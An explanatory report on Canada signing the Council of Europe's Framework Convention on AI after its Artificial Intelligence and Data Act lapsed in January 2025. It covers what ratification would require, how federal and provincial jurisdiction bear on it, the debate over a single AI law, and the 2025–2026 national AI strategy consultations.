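# Canada's signing of the Council of Europe AI convention after the collapse of its AI bill

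## The treaty and the AI bill before January 2025

On 11 February 2025 Canada signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the convention"), which covers AI's possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the first AI treaty that legally binds the states that join it. Five weeks earlier, Canada's AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), had died in Parliament. Canada has not ratified the convention, and the government has since put forward separate privacy and online safety bills instead of a new AI act.

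The Canadian government worked on both the convention and the bill between 2022 and 2024, and lawyers and journalists came to discuss them together. Whether the loss of the bill is an obstacle to ratification depends first on how much of the convention the bill would have implemented.

### The Council of Europe and its convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though the two are easy to confuse. *Harmonizing Global AI Governance*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault written after the convention opened for signature, calls the convention the "EU AI Treaty" throughout. The EU passes laws that bind its 27 members, while the Council of Europe drafts treaties that states can choose to join. Many of these treaties are open to countries outside Europe.

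Canada has been an observer at the Council of Europe since 3 April 1996, alongside the United States, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See. Observers may send people to expert committees and ministerial conferences. According to the Council's *Canada // Observer State*, the Canadian Parliament also sends six members to the organisation's assembly, where they may speak with the president's permission but not vote.

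The convention is meant to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. It sets general principles, such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, and leaves technical rules to others. States that join must give people a way to challenge AI decisions that seriously affect their rights, and must provide for assessing risks to rights and to democratic institutions. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them; for all other companies, each state chooses its own method. The convention does not cover national defence, and states may exempt national security. Paul Meyer (2024), in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, stressed how much room this leaves, since each state may carry out the convention through laws, administrative measures or other means.

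A state joins the treaty in two steps, by signing it and then ratifying it. A state that signs declares that it supports the treaty and may join it. It must then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to meet the treaty's obligations. It agrees to be bound when it ratifies, which governments usually do only once they are satisfied that their laws and practices comply.

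Canada took part in the drafting from early on. The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible, and a second committee negotiated the text from 2022. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Wade Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the talks from interviews with participants. He writes that only member states could vote, but observers could speak, and one observer, the United States, influenced the result as much as anyone. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

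The hardest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover them by default, while allowing states to opt out. The United States would accept firm duties only for public authorities, and wanted companies left out unless a state chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position, which largely prevailed, according to Hoxtell. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the country with "a constructive role" and does not mention the dispute.

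The position drew protest in Canada. Early in 2024, civil society groups and AI experts sent an open letter to five federal ministers, asking them to reject any carve-out for the private sector. The CAIDP's *Call for Action* warned of a "hollowed-out Convention" and argued that any stance other than rejection would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. That argument goes too far, because the Charter binds governments, not companies. The signatories' stronger point, which CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* also records, was the contrast with Ottawa's domestic plans. Canadian negotiators were helping to keep companies out of the convention's firm duties while the government was asking Parliament to pass a bill that applied almost entirely to companies.

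### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government tabled that bill, AIDA, on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The rest of Bill C-27 mainly reformed federal privacy law for the private sector, according to the law firm Blakes. AIDA applied to AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, but not to government institutions' use of AI. Most of its duties concerned "high-impact" systems, a term the bill did not define.

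A business would first have had to determine whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the business would have had to take measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether those measures worked. It would also have had to keep records, publish a description of the system and notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill text reproduced in DWW (2023) defines "harm" narrowly, as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant unjustified adverse treatment on grounds that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. Neither definition covered damage to an election or to the independence of a court.

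AIDA would also have created three crimes. The first was using unlawfully obtained personal information to build or run an AI system. The second was releasing a system that went on to cause serious harm, while knowing that such harm was likely or being reckless about it. The third was releasing a system in order to defraud the public, if someone suffered substantial economic loss.

The bill left much of its detail to later regulations. In March 2023 the government published a companion document explaining the bill, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, holds a copy as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. According to the document, regulations would define which systems were high-impact, what measures businesses had to take and how any scheme of administrative fines would work. The government planned six months of consultation on these regulations, twelve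 months of drafting, three months of consultation on the drafts and three more before they took effect. On that timetable, the regulations would not have taken effect before the end of 2026, even if the bill had passed at the end of 2024.

The minister of innovation, science and industry would have enforced the act. He could have demanded records, ordered an independent audit, ordered a business to stop using a system where harm was imminent, and published details of violations. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have supported him from within his department, which also promotes Canadian industry.

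In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) described unease among members of Parliament and the public that AIDA was "a shell of a bill". He thought the companion document did not answer the fundamental objections. He and others also complained that the government had held no formal public consultation before tabling the bill. Other critics objected that a bill about the dangers of AI did not cover the government's own use of it.

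François-Philippe Champagne, then the minister, replied in November 2023 with a package of amendments. Bill C-27 had passed second reading, the vote on a bill's principle, and had been before the House of Commons industry committee since April, as Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) recounts. The guide that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) attached to the minister's letter runs to twelve pages and concedes a good deal. It proposes to write seven classes of high-impact use into the act itself:

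- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
- decisions about who receives a service, at what price and in what order;
- the use of biometric data to identify people or to judge their behaviour or state of mind;
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which other rules already cover;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
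- policing.

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, but only after weighing set criteria, including the effect on human rights. Developers of general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots, would have to assess and reduce risks before release and make their best efforts to ensure people could detect AI-generated output. Any system that a person might mistake for a human would have to identify itself as AI. The commissioner would gain the power to investigate and audit, but the post would stay within the department and the minister would keep the power to issue orders.

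These changes went at least halfway toward answering the complaint about vagueness. The detailed duties were still left to regulations, which the department defended as a way to keep up with the technology. In response to complaints about consultation, the department could only point to what it had heard since June 2022 and to the consultations it promised after the bill passed. Neither made up for the lack of consultation before the bill was tabled. The department also continued to defend the bill's treatment of government use, arguing that federal institutions work in a different legal setting because the Charter binds them and the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already governs their use of AI. AIDA would still have covered a system that a company sold to the police, a court or a hospital, but the duties would have fallen mainly on the company. An agency that built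 its own tool would not have been subject to them.

### What lawyers and governments made of the two texts

Unlike the bill, the convention starts with public authorities. In the Canadian Bar Association's *Council of Europe Treaty Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a submission on the draft from October of that year, the association's privacy and immigration sections and its ethics subcommittee called it "imperative" that the convention apply to the public sector. They reasoned that customers who dislike how a business uses AI can go elsewhere, but nobody can pick another government. They also wanted the convention to cover the private sector, contrary to the position Canada was backing in the talks. They judged the draft compatible with Canadian values and thought Canada "would be well served" by comprehensive legislation reflecting it.

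Many of their examples came from immigration, where they feared AI could entrench old patterns of discrimination in decisions on visas and refugee claims. AIDA would have done little for these applicants, because the federal government decides their cases and the bill would at most have governed the tools that companies supplied.

In *Share your views* (2023), the Government of Canada invited public comments on its negotiating positions for the convention from 27 November 2023 to 10 January 2024. It cautioned that taking part in the talks did not commit Canada to adopting the resulting convention. It did not ask for comments on how Canada would implement the convention.

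Sookman wrote about that gap in September 2024, about two weeks after the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU had signed. He complained that the government had not formally consulted on joining or implementing the convention, and hoped it would not repeat its mistake with AIDA. His main criticism was that AIDA and the Online Harms Act, a separate government bill on social media, fell "woefully short" of what Canada would need to give the convention full effect. AIDA dealt with the private sector, and the Online Harms Act seemed to him to leave out threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law on purpose.

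"Full effect" is a demanding test, and Sookman credited the government with real steps on its own use of AI, including the Directive on Automated Decision-Making and its impact assessment tool. His argument gives good reason not to treat AIDA as the implementing law, but it gives less support to the claim that Canada could not comply, since the convention accepts administrative measures as well as statutes.

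McCarthy Tétrault compared the two texts and reached a similar verdict. The firm found that AIDA matched the convention on record-keeping, risk assessment, mitigation, notification of harm, public descriptions of systems and the creation of an oversight body, though most of the detail was still to come in regulations. AIDA fell short because it covered only high-impact systems in the private sector and did not address democracy and the rule of law. Champagne's amendments narrowed the second gap by adding courts to the high-impact classes and addressing the wider social risks of general-purpose systems. Even so, the firm concluded that AIDA would need "important revisions" if Canada signed. The firm also explains that signature alone does not bring the duties into force, so strictly the revisions would be needed only if Canada ratified the convention.

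By October 2024, the federal government was "actively assessing" the convention and asking provinces, territories and Indigenous groups whether Canada should sign it, according to Murad Hemmadi's (2024) *Canada mulls signing up to first global treaty on AI* in the business publication The Logic. Hemmadi also noted another mismatch with AIDA, which banned no use of AI outright, whereas the convention requires states to consider whether some uses are harmful enough to ban.

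Yukon, a territory of fewer than 50,000 people, was the only provincial or territorial government in Hemmadi's report to endorse signing. It called the convention a responsible balance of benefits and risks. None of the others opposed signing outright. Quebec and Nova Scotia were still studying the convention, and British Columbia, New Brunswick and Saskatchewan declined to comment because of recent or coming elections. The provinces' positions matter because they run most hospitals, schools and social services, where public bodies use AI on people who have little choice about it. AIDA, a federal bill about trade, would not have regulated those bodies.

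Even if Parliament had passed AIDA with every amendment, the act alone would not have implemented the convention. It would have covered much of the private-sector part, where the convention gives states the most freedom. To cover federal departments, Canada would have had to rely on the Charter, the Treasury Board's directive and any measures it chose to add, and it would have depended on the provinces to cover provincial bodies.

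On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session, and government bills that have not become law by then lapse. Bill C-27, which had been in committee for more than twenty months, lapsed along with the Online Harms Act and other government bills. The House of Commons can vote to revive a lapsed bill in the next session, but this Parliament had no next session because an election was called in March, before members were due to return.

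## The signing in February 2025 and what ratification would require

Canada signed the convention in Paris on 11 February 2025, while France was hosting the international AI Action Summit there. Japan signed at the same ceremony. Eleven others had already signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU (Council of Europe, 2025).

Three ministers welcomed the signing in Global Affairs Canada's news release. Mélanie Joly, the foreign minister, said the convention would reinforce human rights and democratic norms and strengthen transatlantic cooperation. Champagne, who had introduced AIDA in Parliament, spoke of "safeguarding core democratic principles" and of Canada's coming work as president of the G7. He did not mention the bill or a replacement for it. Ginette Petitpas Taylor, president of the Treasury Board, which sets the rules for federal departments, came closest to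 saying how Canada might carry out the convention. She said it fitted the forthcoming AI strategy for the federal public service.

None of the three named an implementing law or gave a date for ratification. The department promised only to keep engaging with "all Canadian partners throughout the implementation process".

In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the organisation's ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention is not yet in force, although several web pages state that it is. Five signatories must ratify first, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so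 the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Canada could supply one of the remaining ratifications, but it is an observer, so it would not count as one of the three member states.

### Duties on public authorities

Article 1(2) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to carry it out. For Canada the important word is "maintain". In the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters wrote that a state may rely on laws and mechanisms it already has, and that this can be just as good as adopting new ones. They also accepted guidance, circulars, internal procedures and court decisions. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty,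 but other parties would find it hard to fault a government for following the drafters' account of what they meant.

States can choose how to meet their duties, but the measures must be effective, and some duties leave less room for choice than others. Article 8 calls for "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Under Article 15, states must seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. The drafters give the example of a chatbot on a government website. A department could satisfy either article with an internal policy.

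Article 14, on remedies, is harder to meet. Where an AI system may significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that records of the system and its use are kept and are available to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. Those people must get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to an authority. Each state decides which effects are significant and how much influence is substantial. The drafters' stated reason for the article was that a right to complain is of little use to people who cannot find out that an AI system was involved.

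Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. A government may sort systems into risk classes by regulation, require the organisations that run them to assess the risks, or combine the two. It may also limit the detailed duties to certain categories of system. The article also requires states to consider bans, but not to impose them. For example, a government that examined live facial recognition and restricted it instead of banning it would have met this requirement.

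Finally, Article 26 requires at least one oversight mechanism that works independently and impartially and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. States may assign the task to existing bodies. The drafters also accepted oversight units inside government, provided they are sufficiently separate from the people they supervise. Canada has a Privacy Commissioner and a Canadian Human Rights Commission, both at arm's length from ministers, but neither has a general mandate over AI. Ottawa could designate them instead of creating a new regulator, but it would have to show that their powers and budgets are sufficient. That is a more serious obstacle than the wording of the other duties.

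The convention's exceptions are limited. Activities that a state exempts for national security must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention covers ordinary police work, so a routine criminal investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would fall under it. If a system has both security and other uses, the convention covers the other uses. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

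Enforcement is light. Each party must report its measures to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention creates no court. Because Canada is not a member of the Council of Europe, it would also have to contribute to the conference's costs.

### Companies and the declarations

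Article 3(1)(b) covers companies that do not act for a public authority. It obliges each state to address the risks of AI in private hands and to file a declaration explaining how it will do so. A state can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the obligation is binding but "does not necessarily require additional legislation", and voluntary measures may count. The drafters expected states that choose other measures to develop their approach over time. A state can amend its declaration at any time.

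The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that under this compromise the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. The Assembly had earlier concluded that companies' voluntary principles were not an adequate way to regulate AI, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly's opinion on the treaty did not change the clause, however, and a state that relies partly on voluntary measures can still cite the drafters' own words in support.

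By October 2026, Overheid.nl listed three declarations under the clause. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors, in a single sentence that named no statute. The EU made the same choice when it ratified, and said it would apply them through its AI Act, which covers companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, with support from other EU law. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures, without specifying them.

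Canada had not filed a declaration, which a state may leave until it ratifies. The kind of declaration Canada chooses will largely determine how much new law it needs. A declaration like the EU's would be difficult to make without something like the AI Act. One like Ukraine's would let the government list the human rights, privacy and consumer laws already in place and add to them later. Canada argued in the negotiations for exempting companies from the firm duties, so the more flexible option seems more likely.

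### How Canada ratifies a treaty

In Canada, the federal cabinet decides whether to ratify a treaty and does not legally need Parliament's consent. *Canada's Approach to the Treaty-Making Process* (Barnett, 2021), a study for the Library of Parliament, sets out the steps. Cabinet approves the text before anyone signs it. The government then tables the treaty in the House of Commons, which has 21 sitting days to consider it and may debate it or hold a non-binding vote. Cabinet can then authorise the foreign minister to sign the instrument of ratification.

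Tabling treaties in the House of Commons has been government policy since 2008, but the law does not require it, and the prime minister can approve exceptions. Mario Simard, a Bloc Québécois MP, proposed a bill that would have required the government to table treaties and to seek the House's advice on major ones. The House defeated the bill on 28 January 2026, according to openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development*.

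Ratifying a treaty does not make it part of Canadian law, so Parliament or the provincial legislatures have to change existing law where it falls short. Under the Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*, the government can move to ratify a treaty once the 21 sitting days are over if no new statute is needed. If one is needed, the government must wait the same 21 days before introducing the bill, and may seek authority to ratify only after the bill has passed. This could add a long delay, since AIDA spent two and a half years in Parliament without passing.

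The Department of Justice determines which timetable applies. Ministers table the treaty with an explanatory memorandum that includes the department's determination, any planned declarations and a description of what falls under provincial jurisdiction. The memorandum for the convention would publicly settle several questions that the signing left open.

Canada has often ratified treaties without passing a new statute. Barnett writes that it has traditionally considered specific implementing laws unnecessary for many treaties, particularly those on human rights. Officials review existing legislation, consult the provinces and outside groups, and conclude that Canada already complies. Courts can still take such a treaty into account. In *Baker*, a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that officials should have given weight to the best interests of the claimant's children, a principle in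 a UN convention that Canada had ratified but never written into its own law. If Canada ratified the AI convention, a person challenging an automated immigration decision could try a similar argument.

Provincial jurisdiction is the harder problem. In the 1937 *Labour Conventions* case, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held that Parliament cannot use a treaty to legislate in areas that belong to the provinces. Other countries nevertheless hold the federal government responsible for what the provinces do. A UN committee once found Canada in breach of a human rights treaty because Ontario funded Catholic schools but not those of other faiths, even though the Canadian constitution protects that funding.

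Article 33, the convention's federal clause, lets a federal state enter a reservation that limits its obligations to what its constitution allows, as long as the convention applies to the central government. Ottawa would then have to inform the provinces of the provisions within their jurisdiction, give a favourable opinion of them, and encourage the provinces to act. This is the only reservation the convention permits, and Canada could still make it when it ratifies. Without it, the convention's duties would apply to every provincial ministry and municipality, because the drafters counted public bodies at all levels as public authorities.

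The reservation would solve the legal problem more easily than the political one. Barnett notes that when a treaty involves provincial legislation, federal policy is to wait until every province and territory supports ratification. As of October 2024, only Yukon had publicly endorsed even signing the convention. The constitution does not require provincial consent, so Ottawa could depart from this policy, but it would still be asking the provinces and territories to carry out much of the treaty.

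### One hiring tool, two employers

The convention's drafters named recruitment among the uses of AI that may affect human rights. Suppose a federal department and a private retailer both buy the same software, which reads job applications, scores the candidates and recommends whom to interview, and each rejects an applicant with a low score.

The department is a public authority, so the convention would apply in full, even if a contractor ran the software. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already governs software like this, which assists or replaces human judgment in decisions about people. Since 2023 it has covered internal functions such as staffing as well as services to the public. Before using the tool, the department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact, and publish the results.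 It must test for bias and meet requirements on notice, explanation and human involvement that grow stricter with the level. The department must also tell applicants what recourse they have. Those who suspect discrimination can complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission.

The department therefore comes close to what Articles 14 and 16 require on risk management and remedies. Oversight is the weak point, because the Treasury Board's own officials supervise the directive and the Treasury Board can rewrite or repeal it without going to Parliament. The Human Rights Commission is independent, but it deals with discrimination, not with problems such as unreliable tools. Ottawa could fix this by giving an existing body the power to review departments' assessments. Across all departments, the directive also leaves out systems that do not make or support decisions about particular people, and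 some of these could affect elections or public debate.

The retailer's applicant has less legal protection. Provincial employment and human rights law covers most private employers and bans discriminatory hiring, whether by a person or a program. But no general Canadian statute requires a retailer to assess a hiring tool's effects on human rights before using it. The federal private-sector privacy act covers job applicants only at federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines. Some provinces have filled part of the gap. Quebec requires a business to tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means, and to explain the main factors on request. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job postings that they use AI to screen applicants. In most other provinces, the applicant may never learn that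 software ranked her.

If Canada made a declaration like Norway's, this would clearly fall short of Articles 14 and 16. Under the "other measures" option, Ottawa could cite the human rights codes, the Quebec and Ontario rules and perhaps a voluntary code for employers as evidence that it had addressed the risk. That claim would be defensible, but these measures would offer little protection to an applicant who does not know there is anything to complain about.

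A federal AI act would not necessarily help her either. The statutes struck down in *Labour Conventions* covered hours of work, weekly rest and minimum wages, and Ottawa had passed them to implement international labour treaties. A federal rule on how a retailer chooses its staff would invite the same objection, that it intrudes on provincial jurisdiction. Parliament has a better claim to regulate the company that sells the software across provincial borders, as AIDA proposed.

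### One AI law or several

Supporters of a horizontal AI law, a single statute with rules for AI across all sectors, can cite the retailer's case. Rules spread over many statutes leave gaps, so whether people are protected depends on where they live and who turned them down. A single law could require risk assessments of all important systems, give everyone the same right to an explanation and put one regulator in charge. It would also be harder to undo than a directive. Sookman's doubts and the Canadian Bar Association's submission also support the case for a single law.

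These are good reasons for passing such a law, but they do not show that the convention requires one. Article 1(2) expressly allows for "specific or horizontal measures". The drafters used "horizontal" to mean laws that apply whatever the technology, such as those on discrimination and data protection, which is almost the opposite of the Canadian sense. Canada already has horizontal measures in the drafters' sense. The point about durability is also weaker than it looks, because ratification would itself make the directive harder to drop. A government that repealed the directive without replacing it would break a treaty obligation, even if no court could order it to reverse the repeal.

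Supporters of the sectoral route need to show, for each duty, that existing measures produce the results the convention describes. The hiring example suggests that they could do this for most of what federal departments do, but not yet for independent oversight. Whether they could do it for companies depends mainly on the declaration.

Switzerland, also a federation outside the EU, has faced the same choice more openly. On 12 February 2025, the day after Canada signed, the Swiss government, the Federal Council, announced in *AI regulation* (2025) that it would ratify the convention and amend Swiss law as necessary. The country has no overarching AI statute. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the federal communications office (BAKOM), the amendments should be as sector-specific as possible. Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025. In February 2026 a government advisory board discussed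 industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards as further ways to implement the convention, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

The Swiss decision is good evidence that a government can plan to ratify without a general AI act, but weaker evidence that existing law is enough. In *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), the law firm Bär & Karrer expects that Switzerland will have to amend its laws on transparency and on risk and impact assessment, the same points on which the Canadian retailer's applicant lacks protection. The sectoral route has also been slow. CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gave the end of 2026 as the expected start of public consultation on the changes, and as of October 2026 neither Switzerland nor Canada had ratified.

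## Evan Solomon's case for lighter regulation and the response, May 2025 to early 2026

Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, and his Liberal Party won a minority government in the April election. In May, Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. Mélanie Joly, who had welcomed the signing of the convention as foreign minister, moved to the industry department. Officials in that department had drafted AIDA.

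Carney wanted the government and the economy to use more AI. In his mandate letter, he told ministers to raise productivity by "deploying AI at scale", according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. Solomon had to explain what this meant for the law.

### What Solomon said in June 2025

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, at a conference in Ottawa. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025) reported that his regulatory focus would be data protection and privacy, and that any other rules would come in steps. He compared AI to a bucking bronco that was hard to saddle, but said the government could make sure that "the horse doesn't kick people in the face".

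The same week, he said that Bill C-27 was "not gone", though the government would have to re-examine it in a new environment. He ruled out consulting 5,000 people, studying best practices abroad and then adopting a Canadian solution alone, which he called a "waste of time".

Solomon was more definite on 23 June, when he told The Logic during a technology festival in Toronto that the government would not bring AIDA back wholesale but was considering which parts to revive. The government would also consult before introducing any new rules, according to *Liberals won't reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues* (Hemmadi, 2025). At an event for executives and investors that day, Solomon said that Canada could not regulate alone and stifle innovation, but "we can't have no regulation and have the Wild West".

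These statements amount to a preference for narrower law, and Solomon never proposed leaving AI unregulated. He summed up his approach that June as "light, tight, right", according to the accounting body CPA Ontario. Carole Piovesan, managing partner of INQ Law, took the phrase to mean tailored and focused regulation. She supported this approach before the House of Commons ethics committee in December and compared it to those of Britain and Singapore, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

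Solomon's main reason was growth. He said that adopting AI across the economy could raise Canada's gross domestic product by up to eight percent, and that overly restrictive laws could cause a "terrible productivity loss". BetaKit pointed to a study by Microsoft Canada and Accenture that forecast a similar gain in labour productivity, but also to research on 7,000 workplaces that found limited gains from chatbots. Microsoft sells AI, so its forecast deserves some caution. Even if AI did bring a large gain, that would not show that rules such as a duty to assess risks would cancel much of it.

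In Paris that week, he said he feared that other states would "leapfrog ahead of us" and that he also feared "unconstrained development without any ethics and values". He said his biggest fear was everyone trying to do something alone, and he wanted Canada and Europe to work together. But he doubted that international limits could work, because the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation".

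Four months earlier, Canada had signed the convention, as had the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. If acting alone was the problem, the convention partly addressed it, but each state still writes its own rules, so a company could face a Canadian requirement with no American equivalent. The United States had also signed under the Biden administration. By June 2025, Hemmadi noted, the Trump administration was warning against "excessive regulation" of AI and threatening to retaliate against governments that imposed new requirements on American technology firms.

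Canadian technology companies mostly liked the new tone. Benjamin Bergen, president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group, welcomed Solomon's approach but wanted more effort to ensure that Canadians owned the technology. Mike Murchison, who runs the AI company Ada, complained that government and business were too averse to risk. He still recommended reintroducing Bill C-27, with additions to promote access to AI alongside regulating its risks.

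### Europe or the United States

University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist, in *Solomon's Choice*, had described the minister's problem in May 2025 as a choice between two models. Trudeau's government had proposed a bill that largely mirrored the EU's AI Act. European lawmakers hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt EU rules, but Geist thought the rush to regulate was now deterring them. The United States under President Trump put growth first and preferred flexible guidelines. If Canada followed Europe, it risked losing companies and capital to the United States, but following the United States risked real harms without an effective legal response. Geist did not recommend either model, but he thought Canada would have to "pick a side".

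The first half of this dilemma assumes that European-style rules drive investment away. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist at the Université de Montréal, called this a "myth" in testimony to the House industry committee, published by openparliament.ca. He said that all but one of the American companies had agreed to the requirements of the EU's legislation and code of practice, and he blamed cautious investors for holding back innovation in Europe and Canada. The companies' agreement is some evidence for his view, but a company may accept European rules to keep its European customers and still prefer to invest elsewhere.

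Geist wrote about domestic law and did not mention the convention. The choice between the two models matters less for ratification than it might seem, because the convention's private-actor clause allows either.

Geist also pointed out that although Solomon had the title of AI minister, responsibility for AI was spread across Industry, Canadian Heritage, Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board, which he expected to cause long delays. Ratification would depend on Justice and the Treasury Board and would also involve Global Affairs Canada, and Solomon ran none of the three.

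Some of the scholars who regretted the lack of an AI law were also critical of AIDA. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025), the McGill University researchers Brandusescu and Sieber criticised how closely the government had tied the bill to economic development. A contributor to the AI Policy Observatory for the World of Work, hosted by the University of Essex, wrote that the bill's failure had left a "significant regulatory gap". The contributor also called the new government's emphasis "techno-nationalist", meaning that it treated domestic AI development as essential to growth and national security. Both pieces are about Canadian law and policy, not the convention.

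### The October 2025 consultation

The government opened a 30-day public consultation on 1 October 2025 about a renewed national AI strategy rather than a bill. Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people from business, universities and other organisations to advise on the strategy.

The industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public 26 questions, which it later printed in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). None mentioned the convention. Three were about safe AI and public trust, including one on what "frameworks, standards, regulations and norms" Canada needed. Most of the others were about research, investment, infrastructure, skills and getting more organisations to use AI.

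Within weeks, civil liberties and human rights groups were organising a boycott. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) published their open letter to Joly, Solomon and the task force as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. The BCCLA signed it, as did both Canadian branches of Amnesty International and law professors including Lisa Austin, Jane Bailey and Gideon Christian. By 1 November, more than 40 organisations and over 120 individuals had signed, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025).

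They wanted the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, rewrite a survey they considered biased towards business, and add task force members who could speak for people harmed by AI. They wrote that Solomon's remark about "over-indexing" suggested "a troubling lack of understanding" of AI's harms. Their examples included discriminatory hiring tools, questionable immigration decisions, wrongful arrests and sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos).

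Many of these are human rights risks of the kind the convention covers, but the signatories did not mention it. They also did not call for a successor to AIDA or any other specific statute. They said they did not all agree on remedies, so the letter is good evidence of distrust in the process but weaker evidence of support for a single AI law.

Much of that distrust went back to AIDA. According to Mckelvey's (2025) email seeking signatures, *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, several of the organisers had worked on the bill. Andrew Clement, a University of Toronto computer scientist who also signed, had examined public records of the government's meetings on Bill C-27 and counted 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups, BetaKit reported.

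Another coalition, made up of charities and other social organisations, tried to work with the government. It proposed a council of civil society and community representatives alongside the task force, according to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*.

Solomon did not extend the public deadline. At a conference in Montreal in late October, he promised a privacy bill that might set age restrictions for chatbots and give people a right to have deepfakes deleted. Karadeglija (2025) reported for The Canadian Press that he still rejected a wide-ranging approach to AI.

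Other speakers at the event pressed Solomon to go further, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws as experts warn Canada is behind*. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, asked for strong enforcement powers and called them "low-hanging fruit". Michael McGrath, the EU's commissioner for justice and the rule of law, argued that rules help innovation. Bengio said Canada needed international treaties as well as regulation. BetaKit does not report any of them mentioning the convention, which Canada had signed eight months earlier.

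The boycotters then held their own People's Consultation on AI. It opened in January 2026 with a deadline of 15 March, according to Citizen Lab's *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026). The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition that monitors national security policy, argued for domestic regulation in *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI: Government Regulation of AI Needed*. In its submission, ICLMG (2026) blamed a lack of regulation for harm to people's rights and livelihoods, including through surveillance and profiling.

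The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions for the government, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. Several discussed a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activities but had not told the police.

### What the government heard

ISED published its summary of the official consultation on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada* (2026). More than 11,300 people and organisations responded, which ISED called a record for the department, and the task force wrote 32 reports. Officials used several AI models to sort the public's 64,600 answers and the task force's reports by theme, and human reviewers checked the results.

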